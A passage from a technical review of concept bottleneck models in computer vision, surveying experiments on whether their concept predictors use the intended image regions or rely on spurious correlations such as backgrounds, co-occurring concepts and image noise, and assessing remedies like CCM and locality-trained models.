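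That search could choose any pixel values, including ones unlike anything in the dataset, so it measures how much an adversary could change the model's prediction. In a milder test, masking the relevant shape changed the seven-layer model's prediction by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.05 for masking an unrelated shape. So in ordinary use, this model's predictions did depend mostly on the relevant shape.

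With real photographs, the results were worse. For birds, the experimenters blacked out the area around a body part. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, each concept was whether one of ten kinds of object was present, and the experimenters blacked out the objects. They also tested the label-free bottleneck and two other newer designs. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and a probabilistic bottleneck treats that vector as uncertain. The table shows the average change in a concept's prediction.

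| Data | Model | Relevant region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.024 | 0.008 |

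In bird images, hiding the part a concept describes affected the concept's prediction hardly more than hiding another part. In one example, hiding the tail did not change the prediction for "tail colour". Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic bottlenecks, partly because irrelevant changes affect their predictions less. But in bird images, relevant changes barely affect their predictions either, so those predictions can't depend much on the relevant parts.

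Another experiment varied the share of concept combinations in the training data from 25% to 100% and measured how far predictions could differ between two images with the same true value for a concept. With half of the combinations, this gap fell to 0.06 on the artificial images and 0.14 on birds and COCO. That fits the theorem, because including more combinations weakens the correlations between concepts. But training sets with more combinations also had more images, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, likewise found that high correlation makes models more likely to confuse concepts, and that reweighting the loss showed some promise as a remedy.

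### What 95% accuracy means on the bird data

Another problem with the bird benchmark is that every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A jointly trained bottleneck scored 94.8% when trained and tested on the species-level labels, but 80.2% when the annotations of individual photographs were used instead.

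Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% on the species-level labels only by using cues to the species. This limit is probably a little too strict, because each photograph had only one annotator and a perfect detector would not repeat that person's mistakes. Still, when they kept only the annotations marked as definite, agreement with the species-level labels rose to just 84%, so careless guesses are not the main reason for the disagreement.

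They also built a model that scores each concept from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, which shows exactly where the evidence comes from. They trained one version on species-level labels and another on annotations of individual photographs. In the species-level version, the strongest patch was close to the correct part for 80% of the head concepts they checked but only 18% of the body concepts. In the photograph-level version, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is a good guide to the species, and the species-level version often used it to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail as well, yet its concept accuracy was 90%. Blurring the part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by 0.755 for the head but only 0.135 for other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

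This is stronger evidence than masking alone, because the two versions differ only in their labels. It also shows that a model restricted to small patches can still use the wrong ones.

### When correlations between concepts help

Inferring the colour of a bird's tail from the rest of its body is sometimes reasonable. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so someone who can see only the wings has good reason to guess that the tail is grey. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, argue that existing models make too little use of such relationships between concepts.

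They apply this to interventions, in which an expert supplies the true values of some concepts and an algorithm fills in each of the others with the average value of the most similar supplied concepts. When similarity was based on how often concepts occur together in the training labels, filling in concepts this way improved species predictions as long as the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. When it was based on the internal representations of two existing methods, accuracy on birds fell by up to 10%. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports that adjusting the remaining concepts after an intervention raises concept and label accuracy.

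These gains are real where the correlations hold. They hold unusually well in the bird data, because the majority vote gives every member of a species the same concepts. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik give a medical example, in which patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. That correlation is less reliable because it depends on how a hospital treats its patients. A model that inferred lesions from devices would miss lesions in untreated patients, just like the model that relied on chest drains.

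Where a model stores the correlation also matters. Anyone can inspect a separate table of how often concepts occur together, and a new hospital can replace it with its own. If the correlation is inside the concept predictor, a doctor who reads "lung lesion: 0.9" can't tell whether the model detected a lesion or only a device that often appears with one.

### Several meanings that give the same labels

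Even when a dataset contains every combination of concepts, a model can also learn the wrong meanings for them if the labels are its only guide. This can happen in bottlenecks trained without concept annotations. For example, a car has to stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so a model trained only on the car's actions can confuse the two and still predict every action correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Early work assumed a fixed rule from concepts to labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extended that work to models that also learn the rule.

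Let a be the map from the true concept values c to the values the model predicts, b the label predictor, and b* the true rule. The training labels cannot distinguish the model from the truth if

b(a(c)) = b*(c)

for every combination c in the training data. The model has the intended meaning if each predicted concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, and b applies the true rule to them. Changing the order of the concepts or renaming their values is allowed, provided that b undoes the change. Any other pair (a, b) that fits the training data perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

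There are many more shortcuts when the model also has to learn the rule that maps concepts to labels. In one test task, the model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

They prove that a model will learn both the concepts and the label predictor correctly, up to reordering and renaming, under these conditions:

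- The input always reveals the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label without ambiguity.
- If two sets of concept values lead to different labels, the label predictor is less confident about a mixture of them than about the clearer of the two.
- No deterministic shortcut exists, meaning that no wrong pair of fixed maps a and b fits every combination in the training data.
- The model reaches the maximum possible likelihood on the true distribution of inputs and labels.

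The first two are hard to meet in medicine, where an X-ray may not show a finding clearly and concept lists are usually incomplete. Checking the fourth by counting requires knowing the true rule b*, which is often what the model is supposed to learn. Each combination missing from the training data also removes a constraint, which can allow more shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of model on four tasks without concept labels. The table gives the range of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

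| Task | Models tested | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 6 | 0.76–0.98 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 6 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.07–0.49 |
| Class of a computer-generated scene | 3 | 0.99 | 0.19–0.25 |
| Driving decisions | 2 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.43–0.44 |

Most of the models learned the concepts well on the first task, which provably has no shortcuts, but none did on the other three. One model was given the true rule in advance, but its concept score on the odd-sum task was still only 0.43. The driving result is harder to interpret because the models also predicted the labels poorly on that task, and the theory is about models that predict them perfectly.

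On the odd-sum and scene tasks, three remedies failed to improve the quality of the concepts or the label predictor, even in combination: making the model reconstruct its input, spreading its predictions over more concepts, and training it to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image. The last one did keep different concepts from merging. Concept labels, by contrast, helped on every measure.

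Concept labels don't guarantee a correct label predictor if the training data lacks some combinations of concepts. In a biased version of the odd-sum task, the training data never had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second digit's value from the first's. This gives the right answer for every training pair: 0 for two even or two odd digits, and 1 for odd followed by even. For an 8 followed by a 3, it gives −1, which is not a possible label.

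A bottleneck trained on these data without concept labels had a label F1 of 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the missing kind. Adding labels for all the concepts raised F1 on the missing kind only to 0.40. Also training the label predictor directly on true concepts and their labels raised it to 0.97. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that when two concepts are strongly correlated, the label predictor can use either one, whatever the true rule is. A model can therefore predict concepts accurately and still rely on a spurious one.

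Fewer labels may be enough to establish what a concept means. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image per digit to rule out wrong assignments. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that if the data can't distinguish between several candidate concepts, the model should spread its probability evenly over them instead of choosing one. One example may be enough for a digit, which fills its image. But a single X-ray labelled "bone spur" that came from a mobile scanner would leave open whether the label refers to the spur or to the look of that scanner's images.

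## Inspections of what concept predictors respond to

Raman and colleagues masked parts of images to test whether concept predictions changed. Another common tool is the saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel influences one of a network's outputs. For a bottleneck model, researchers compute the map for a single concept, such as "leg colour", and check whether the most influential pixels lie on the bird's legs.

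The simplest map is the gradient ∂gⱼ/∂xₚ, which is how fast the value of concept j changes as pixel p gets brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and adds up the gradients on the way from there to the real image x:

(xₚ − x′ₚ) · ∫₀¹ ∂gⱼ(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xₚ dt.

These influences sum over all pixels to gⱼ(x) − gⱼ(x′), the difference between the concept's value for the image and for the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead works backwards from the concept's value. It divides that value among the neurons of the previous layer, keeping the total constant, and repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

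The earlier "bone spur" predictor computes 0.5C + 0.5S. Suppose C is now the brightness of a pixel on the edge of the bone, and S is the brightness of a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. The gradient is 0.5 at both places, so the map marks the tag as strongly as the bone, and anyone who looks at it can see that the predictor relies on the tag.

### Maps of bird concepts

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to make saliency maps for joint and independent bottleneck models. They used the bird data with Koh and colleagues' species-level labels, and chose training images for which both models predicted the concept correctly. A concept such as "wing pattern" has several possible values (solid, spotted, striped), so they made a map for each value and averaged them. The "wing pattern"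 maps covered the entire bird. The "leg colour" maps missed the leg with all three methods, and the "bill shape" maps concentrated on areas other than the bill.

The independent model's maps were no better than the joint model's, although its concept predictor is trained without the label loss. Removing that loss therefore doesn't make a predictor respond to the right part when the concept labels depend only on the species.

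The evidence from the saliency maps is too thin to support Margeloiu and colleagues' broad conclusion that concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. They published examples for three concepts, all from bird images, though they also trained models on the knee X-rays. They didn't count how often the maps missed their target, and they suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

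Their knee experiment is stronger because it doesn't rely on maps. They trained bottlenecks with only one concept and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. Predicting the grade from the true value gave a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models reached 0.44 to 0.50, so their predicted concept must have carried information about the grade that the true value doesn't contain. Sequential and independent models stayed between 0.56 and 0.79, close to the errors from the true values.

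Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the inspection with relevance propagation. Their four concept bottleneck models, trained on the same species-level labels, had concept accuracies of 95% to 97%. The relevance maps again spread over the whole bird, and the eyes stood out most often. For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked much the same.

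They also measured how far the peak of each map was from the annotated position of the body part. With relevance propagation, the average distance was about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in a square of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, so the peaks were closer than chance but still too far to lie on a leg or a beak. Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar test by Huang and colleagues, who tried eight underlying networks and found that for most concepts in standard bottleneck models, the map peaked away from the corresponding body part.

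### Playing cards and chest X-rays

Furby and colleagues blamed the species-level labels and tested that explanation in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024), using generated images of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the label is the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker. Each version of the dataset has 10,000 images, and every card annotated as present is visible.

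One version of the card dataset draws three of the 52 cards at random. Another balances the hand ranks, so some cards appear together more often than others. The third gives each hand rank one fixed set of three cards, like the species-level bird labels. Furby and colleagues also trained bottlenecks on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with 13 concepts such as "lung opacity" and "fracture". Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. They compared the maps for the X-rays with outlines that radiologists had drawn around the findings.

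| Training data | Concept accuracy | Share of positive relevance on the named card or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.9% | mostly 70–80% |
| Cards balanced by rank | 99.9% | mostly 70–80% |
| One fixed set of cards per rank | 99.99% | low for most concepts |
| Chest X-rays | 75.2% | under 40% |

With varied hands, the predictors clearly relied on the right card. A network trained without concept labels had 30% to 40% on the named card, close to the 33% that an even spread over three cards would give. With fixed hands, concept accuracy was slightly higher, but most maps highlighted the wrong cards. For example, the two and the four of hearts always appeared together, so a model could not learn to tell them apart from the training data.

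The results are therefore consistent with the bird studies. An unmodified bottleneck can learn to predict a concept from the right part of the image if the training data contains no easier cue, but it may not if concepts always occur together. Even varied combinations don't guarantee success. Two of the fixed hands share only the four of diamonds, yet that card isn't among the concepts the models located well.

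Furby and colleagues conclude that models need both accurate annotations and varied combinations of concepts. The card experiment supports only the need for varied combinations, because the annotations were accurate in all three versions. The evidence from chest X-rays, which are closer to a real application, is mixed. Maps for different concepts highlighted different regions, and those for "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue) and "pleural effusion" mostly fell inside the outlines in the published example. The map for "support devices" missed the device, but the model also failed to predict that concept. In versions of CheXpert that Furby and colleagues made with one fixed set of concepts per class, the maps highlighted similar areas whatever the concept. These versions also had far fewer images, between 636 and 44,974, so the fixed concept sets may not be the only cause.

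### How far to trust the maps

The choice of attribution method affects the result. In the 2023 bird study, Integrated Gradients put the peaks for the same model about a third further from the body part than relevance propagation did. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models, measured the share of a map's influence that falls inside the annotated region. Supervised bottlenecks with high concept accuracy scored only about 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part, two collections of photographs with outlined object parts. The attribution method changed the scores and sometimes the ranking of the models. The Pascal-Part score is low partly because its parts are small, so even a slightly blurred map spills over their edges.

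A map that highlights the right place can also be misleading. In the fixed-hands version of the card data, the map for the "five of clubs" concept seemed correct, but the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts also highlighted the five of clubs. The models were using that card as evidence for the whole hand, so the first map matched its concept only by coincidence.

Shortcuts that nobody suspects are even harder to detect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) considers an engineer who is given a model that detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag, but who doesn't know about the tag. With the 0.5C + 0.5S predictor, the engineer could miss the shortcut by inspecting an X-ray that has no tag. S is then 0, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns no influence to the tag's position, even though adding a tag would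 raise the concept's value by 0.5. Other shortcuts are in the same place as the concept. If one scanner produces sharper images, a "bone spur" predictor could respond to the sharpness of the bone's edge, and its map would highlight exactly the area a radiologist expects.

Conversely, a map that highlights the wrong part of the image doesn't prove that the model will fail after a distribution shift. A predictor that infers leg colour from a bird's head will remain accurate on new backgrounds as long as the species stay the same, but it will fail on a bird with a familiar head and unfamiliar legs. *CBM-Bench* includes a test of this kind, SUB, which inserts concepts to create new combinations. The models it tested could not identify the inserted concepts.

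For birds, at least, the conclusion doesn't depend on saliency maps, because the masking experiments described earlier also found that predictions barely respond to the named part. Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar finding that the concept scores of label-free bottlenecks kept 87% to 90% of their value after researchers deleted the concept's region.

### Training concepts to be local

Several newer designs aim to make the predictor use the relevant part of the image. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) produces a map for each concept as part of its prediction. A small layer scores every concept at every position in the image, and an attention module combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to give the concept values. One term in the training loss rewards compact maps, but the model needs no annotations of where concepts are.

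The method was tested on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs with outlines for 18 attributes such as "horn" and "tail". The table compares it with a post-hoc bottleneck and an earlier method by Selvaraj and colleagues, all built on the same type of network. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the shared area divided by the area of the map.

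| Measure | Post-hoc bottleneck | Selvaraj and colleagues' method | SL-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 40.0% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| Overlap with the outline | 4.7% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Precision of the map | 13.9% | 39.3% | 44.6% |

Zhang and colleagues say that SL-CBM surpasses the other methods in locality, but its overlap is slightly lower than that of Selvaraj and colleagues' method. The gain is in precision, which a loss that favours compact maps should improve. SL-CBM also supplies its own maps, while those of the other models come from Grad-CAM, a separate saliency method, so some of the difference may lie in the maps rather than in what the models use.

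The intervention results avoid that problem. On the bird data, replacing predicted concepts with true ones reduced SL-CBM's errors but made the other two models worse. This suggests that SL-CBM's label predictor had learned to use concept values closer to their intended meaning. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness to distribution shift.

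Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, argue that a map highlighting the right region isn't enough to show that a concept prediction depends on that region, because a deep network's features at one position can encode information from elsewhere in the image. They train their model, EA-CBM, using outlines of the concepts in the training images. They also train it on copies of images in which either the concept's region or a different region of similar size is disrupted. The loss is lower when the concept value falls in the first case and stays the same in the second. The second case serves as a comparison because disrupting any part of an image can change a prediction.

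Yan and colleagues scored the models by whether the peak of a concept's map fell close to the annotated part. On six datasets, EA-CBM beat the best of twelve other bottleneck models by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. With outlines and concept labels for only 5% of the training images, it still led by 3.4 to 29.3 points. Needing fewer outlines makes the method more practical for medicine, where a specialist has to draw them. Other designs include *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), which uses concepts generated by a language model, and *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026), which assigns each concept to a fixed body part.

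Locality training should help most against shortcuts that occupy their own part of the image, such as a hospital tag or a chest drain. It offers little protection against differences in sharpness or contrast, which also appear inside the correct region.

### Shortcuts inherited from other models

Annotation-free bottlenecks take their concepts from a pretrained model, so they can inherit its errors. If CLIP gives photographs of water a high score for "webbed feet", a concept predictor trained to match CLIP will learn to do the same. Its concept accuracy will still look excellent, because the only available measure is agreement with CLIP.

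A study of skin lesions shows that such concepts can be far from the features their names suggest. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) explain an existing image classifier without changing it, so their method is not a concept bottleneck, but it uses similar components. A language model proposes 25 concepts for each diagnosis, and a medical version of CLIP scores how well each concept matches each position in an image. The method then reconstructs the classifier's internal activations from these concepts.

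For a classifier trained on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin images, the maps for most concepts highlighted the border of the lesion or the skin around it. The maps for "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" highlighted a ring around a mole but not its pigmented centre. For melanoma, the maps for "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" highlighted the margin and the nearby skin. Some of these concept names describe borders or surroundings, so not all of these maps are misplaced.

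Akash and colleagues infer that the classifier relied mainly on the texture inside the lesion rather than on the surrounding skin. Removing the named concepts changed its predictions much less than in a similar test on retinal photographs, with a deletion score of 0.418 against 0.954. The concepts had largely missed the texture, so the fault was in the explanation. A concept bottleneck model makes its diagnoses from its concepts, so if those concepts responded to the surrounding skin, its diagnoses would depend on that skin.

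*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotation-free bottlenecks do nothing to stop the concept layer from learning spurious correlations. The paper doesn't test this on bottlenecks, but its experiments show how strong such correlations can be in a CLIP-based classifier. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in all 1,000 generated images. When the images also showed firemen, it recognised only 5.3% of the peafowl and labelled 93.4% of the images "fire truck".

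Another approach takes the concepts from the network that the bottleneck is meant to replace. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a trained network's activations into separate features. GPT-4.1 named each feature from example images, then labelled about 1,000 images per concept to train the bottleneck. Some names were doubtful. For ordinary moles, the model had a few concepts about skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting of the skin around the mole.

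De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concepts of an existing method, VLG-CBM, with random words. On the bird data, the method still matched the ordinary network's accuracy while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in photographs of those species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species, and the concept's name had almost no effect on what the predictor learned.

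De Santis and colleagues' own predictors averaged an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 on held-out images of birds and 0.81 on those of skin lesions. But they note that the labels came from GPT-4.1, so a high score shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. The label predictor is open to inspection, but the concept predictor remains a black box. De Santis and colleagues say the field still lacks a systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

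*AnyBottle* acknowledges a similar limit. It chooses concepts based on where the bottleneck disagrees with a "teacher", an ordinary classifier built on the same pretrained network. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, a bottleneck that matches the teacher will reproduce the shortcut. For example, if the teacher were a skin classifier that used the rulers in some photographs, the method would favour any "ruler" concept in the pool.

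The proposed safeguard is human review, which is easier with fewer concepts. On five of six image datasets, *AnyBottle* needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier that used the whole pool. The exception was the skin lesion dataset, where it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Review is therefore hardest on the only medical image dataset in the comparison. Even a short list of concept names would not show which concepts are contaminated by spurious correlations.

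## Experiments with planted shortcuts in bird photographs

Inspections can show that a concept predictor responds to the wrong part of an image, but not how much accuracy the model loses when a correlation changes. To measure that loss, researchers plant a shortcut. They add a feature that correlates with the label in the training images, then change or remove it in the test images. If nothing else differs, changing the feature must have caused any drop in accuracy. But the researchers choose how strong the correlation is, so these experiments don't show how common such correlations are in real data.

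Most of the experiments use the bird photographs, as does most research on concept bottlenecks. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the datasets in 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 papers used the bird photographs.

### A new background for every species

Koh and colleagues built the first of these tests, a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of location photographs. In the training set, each species always appears in its own randomly chosen kind of scene, such as a forest path for black-billed cuckoos. For the test set, Koh and colleagues reshuffled the scenes, which put the cuckoos in coffee shops. This is harsher than removing the backgrounds, because a network that has learned to associate coffee shops with another species will tend to mistake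 the cuckoos for that species. Researchers still use the dataset as a benchmark, for example in *AIM* (2025), which trains image classifiers to mask parts of the image.

The table compares the errors on TravelingBirds with those on the ordinary photographs.

| Model | Species error, ordinary | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, ordinary | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
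| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network was the most accurate model on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds, where the bottleneck models were 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate. That comparison is sound because all the models were given the same images, but the increase from the ordinary error to the TravelingBirds error is harder to interpret. Pasting a bird into a coffee shop removes its natural habitat and can leave visible edges, so some of the increase may come from the editing rather than from breaking the link between background and species. A test set with the training backgrounds would separate the two effects, but errors are reported only for the reshuffled backgrounds.

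The bottlenecks still misidentified almost half of the birds. Their concept error was about 7%, or about eight wrong concepts per photograph, compared with about four on the ordinary images. Always answering "absent" would give an error of about 10%. If each concept is present in a tenth of the species, a predictor that used only the background would be wrong about 18% of the time, because it would give each bird the concepts of some other species. The concept predictors had therefore lost much of their advantage over always answering "absent", though they hadn't simply memorised the backgrounds.

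### Why sharing concepts helps, and when it stops helping

Koh and colleagues explain the advantage by the fact that several species share each concept. Black wings appear in front of many different scenes, which weakens the link between the concept and any one scene. The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that there are N equally common species, each with its own background, and that m of them share a concept. The correlation between the concept and the background of one of those species is then

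r = √[(N − m) / (m(N − 1))].

When only one species has a concept (m = 1), the concept's correlation with that species' background is r = 1, the same as the species' own correlation with it. With 200 species, r falls to 0.31 when ten share the concept and to 0.21 when twenty do. Koh and colleagues kept only attributes present in at least ten species, so none of their concepts had a correlation above 0.31 with any single background.

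Sharing concepts across species doesn't remove the shortcut, however. The training background still identifies the species, and the species determines all 112 concept values. A network that learned which twenty scenes go with black wings could predict that concept perfectly without using the wings in the image. This rule is only harder to learn than one that links each species to a single scene.

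The protection disappears when the species that share a concept also share a background. If every bird with webbed feet appeared in front of water, the water would predict webbed feet as well as it predicts any species, and a single rule linking water to webbed feet would cover all of those species. The protection also disappears when there are few classes. With two diagnoses, two scanners and a finding that occurs in only one of the diagnoses, N = 2 and m = 1, so r is 1 again. Medical tasks often have only a few labels, so they are closer to this case than to one with 200 species.

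Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds a toy experiment. They don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, but they say a bottleneck can do so when the artefacts in the training data are more correlated with the label than with the concepts. TravelingBirds meets this condition because they assigned the backgrounds by species.

### The same test with newer models

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with newer designs, using either all the concepts or an incomplete set. Many of these designs let extra information from the image reach the label predictor, as a side channel does. In a concept embedding model, for example, the vector for "black wing" varies between photographs. When an expert corrects the concept, the model switches to its vector for the right value, but that vector also depends on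 the image, so the background can still affect the prediction.

Their own model, MixCEM, limits this extra information. For each concept it learns one fixed vector for "present" and one for "absent", and adds a part that depends on the image:

vector for the image = fixed vector + (1 − H) · image-dependent part,

where H is the uncertainty of the concept prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model is unsure about a concept, it relies mostly on the fixed vector.

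With the incomplete concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models on the reshuffled backgrounds. When all the available concepts were corrected, it was more accurate than IntCEM, a concept embedding model trained with interventions in mind, by more than ten percentage points. With the full set of concepts and no corrections, a probabilistic bottleneck did better than MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the fixed vectors both models use help because they block information unrelated to the concepts.

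That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the fixed vectors from other differences between the models. MixCEM's safeguard also depends on concept predictions being uncertain when the input is unusual. This works for the random image noise used in other tests, which made the predictions less certain. A misleading background may not have that effect, because a predictor that has learned to associate a forest path with black wings can confidently predict black wings for a bird that doesn't have them.

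### A shortcut in the image noise

Wang and colleagues planted a shortcut that is much harder to see. They added noise to the photographs and linked its strength to the species, as if some birds were harder to photograph in the wild. They used ten noise levels, from none to the maximum, and assigned each to about twenty species. The clean test images had no added noise.

The researchers first made sure that both of their causal conditions held. To keep the concepts independent of the shortcut, they trained the concept predictor on separate copies of the images that all had the same strength of noise. To make the noise redundant, they set its strength according to the species predicted by a bottleneck trained on clean images, so the noise carried no information about the species beyond what the concepts carried.

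The table shows accuracy on test images that keep the link from training and on clean test images. The last two rows show the two versions of the concept credible model, Wang and colleagues' remedy for incomplete concepts.

| Model | Noise linked to species | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Network given both image and concepts | 76.0% | 69.7% |
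| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Removing the noise made the images easier to see, but the standard network's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. The bottleneck's accuracy barely changed. It was about four points lower than the standard network's with the noise present and 17 points higher without it. A network given the concepts as well as the image lost about six points.

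The saliency maps did not reveal this. Wang and colleagues made Integrated Gradients maps for three randomly chosen photographs, and the maps for all the models concentrated on the bird. Noise covers the whole image, so a map has no particular place to highlight.

Theory predicts the bottleneck's stability, because its concept predictor was trained without the link between noise and species. The experiment therefore confirms that clean concepts protect a model, but doesn't test whether ordinary training produces them.

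### How the two remedies work

CCM RES is the version that fits its second component, f_x, to the error left by the bottleneck (the residual):

f_RES(x) = f_CBM(x) + f_x(x).

In the earlier linear example, where Y = C + U and the shortcut S equals the concept C throughout training, this works only if the unlisted concept U is unrelated to S.

Suppose instead that C, S and U all have mean 0 and variance 1, and that U has a correlation of 0.6 with the other two. The bottleneck gives C a weight of 1.6, because C now stands in for part of U. The residual is U − 0.6C, so the second network has to take away 0.6C. It cannot distinguish C from S, and the solution with the smallest weights divides the correction equally between them. The final prediction is

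1.3C + U − 0.3S,

which is exactly right in training and wrong by 0.3(C − S) afterwards. The residual step has introduced the shortcut into a model whose concepts were clean.

CCM EYE instead trains one label predictor on the concepts f_c(x) and on the features f_x(x) of a standard network:

f_EYE(x) = θ_x · f_x(x) + θ_c · f_c(x).

It adds λJ to the training loss, where

J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²).

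The first norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the second is the square root of the sum of their squares. The weights on the standard network's features appear twice in J, so they are penalized more than weights on the concepts. In the linear example, the predictors (1 − t)C + U + tS all fit the training data perfectly. J is 4.00 for t = 1, which uses the shortcut instead of C, 3.08 for an even split, and 2.41 for t = 0, which ignores the shortcut. Minimizing J therefore selects the right predictor. Unlike CCM RES, this penalty doesn't require U and S to be unrelated.

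Wang and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't make the model significantly less accurate than a standard network on validation data with the training link. This rule can preserve the shortcut if S contains information about the label that C and U don't, because ignoring S would then reduce accuracy on those data. Neither method can separate S from U if S is a function of U.

Both methods also depend on concepts being free of spurious correlations. CCM EYE's penalty is designed to favour trusted concepts, so it also favours any shortcut they contain. If the "bone spur" value partly reflects the scanner, for example, the model is still penalised only lightly for using it.

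### Learning the concepts from biased images

In the decisive test, Wang and colleagues trained the concept predictor on biased images. The noise matched the species with probability T and was random otherwise. They kept the training data for the rest of the model the same, so the standard network's accuracy on clean images did not change with T. CCM RES and CCM EYE did better than the other models except at T = 1, when the noise always matched the species.

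Wang and colleagues conclude that their methods work relatively well unless the concepts are extremely corrupted. But the methods lost their lead at T = 1, the one setting that matches ordinary practice. Developers normally train both parts of a bottleneck on the same images, so the concept data have the same link as the label data. At lower values of T, the concept predictor was trained on images that broke the link, while the rest of the model was not. Increasing the link in both datasets together would have been a more realistic test.

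The result agrees with the earlier algebra, in which the ambiguity between concept and shortcut disappears once the link between them has exceptions. The biased concepts may still have done harm, even though the model outperformed the others.

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced randomly chosen concepts with random numbers. With 100 concepts replaced, a linear model that also received the noise strength did significantly better than one with only the concepts, so the shortcut was no longer redundant. The plain bottleneck's performance dropped sharply because it had no other source of information. Both CCM methods outperformed the alternatives on clean images until no real concepts remained, when they did about as well as the standard network.

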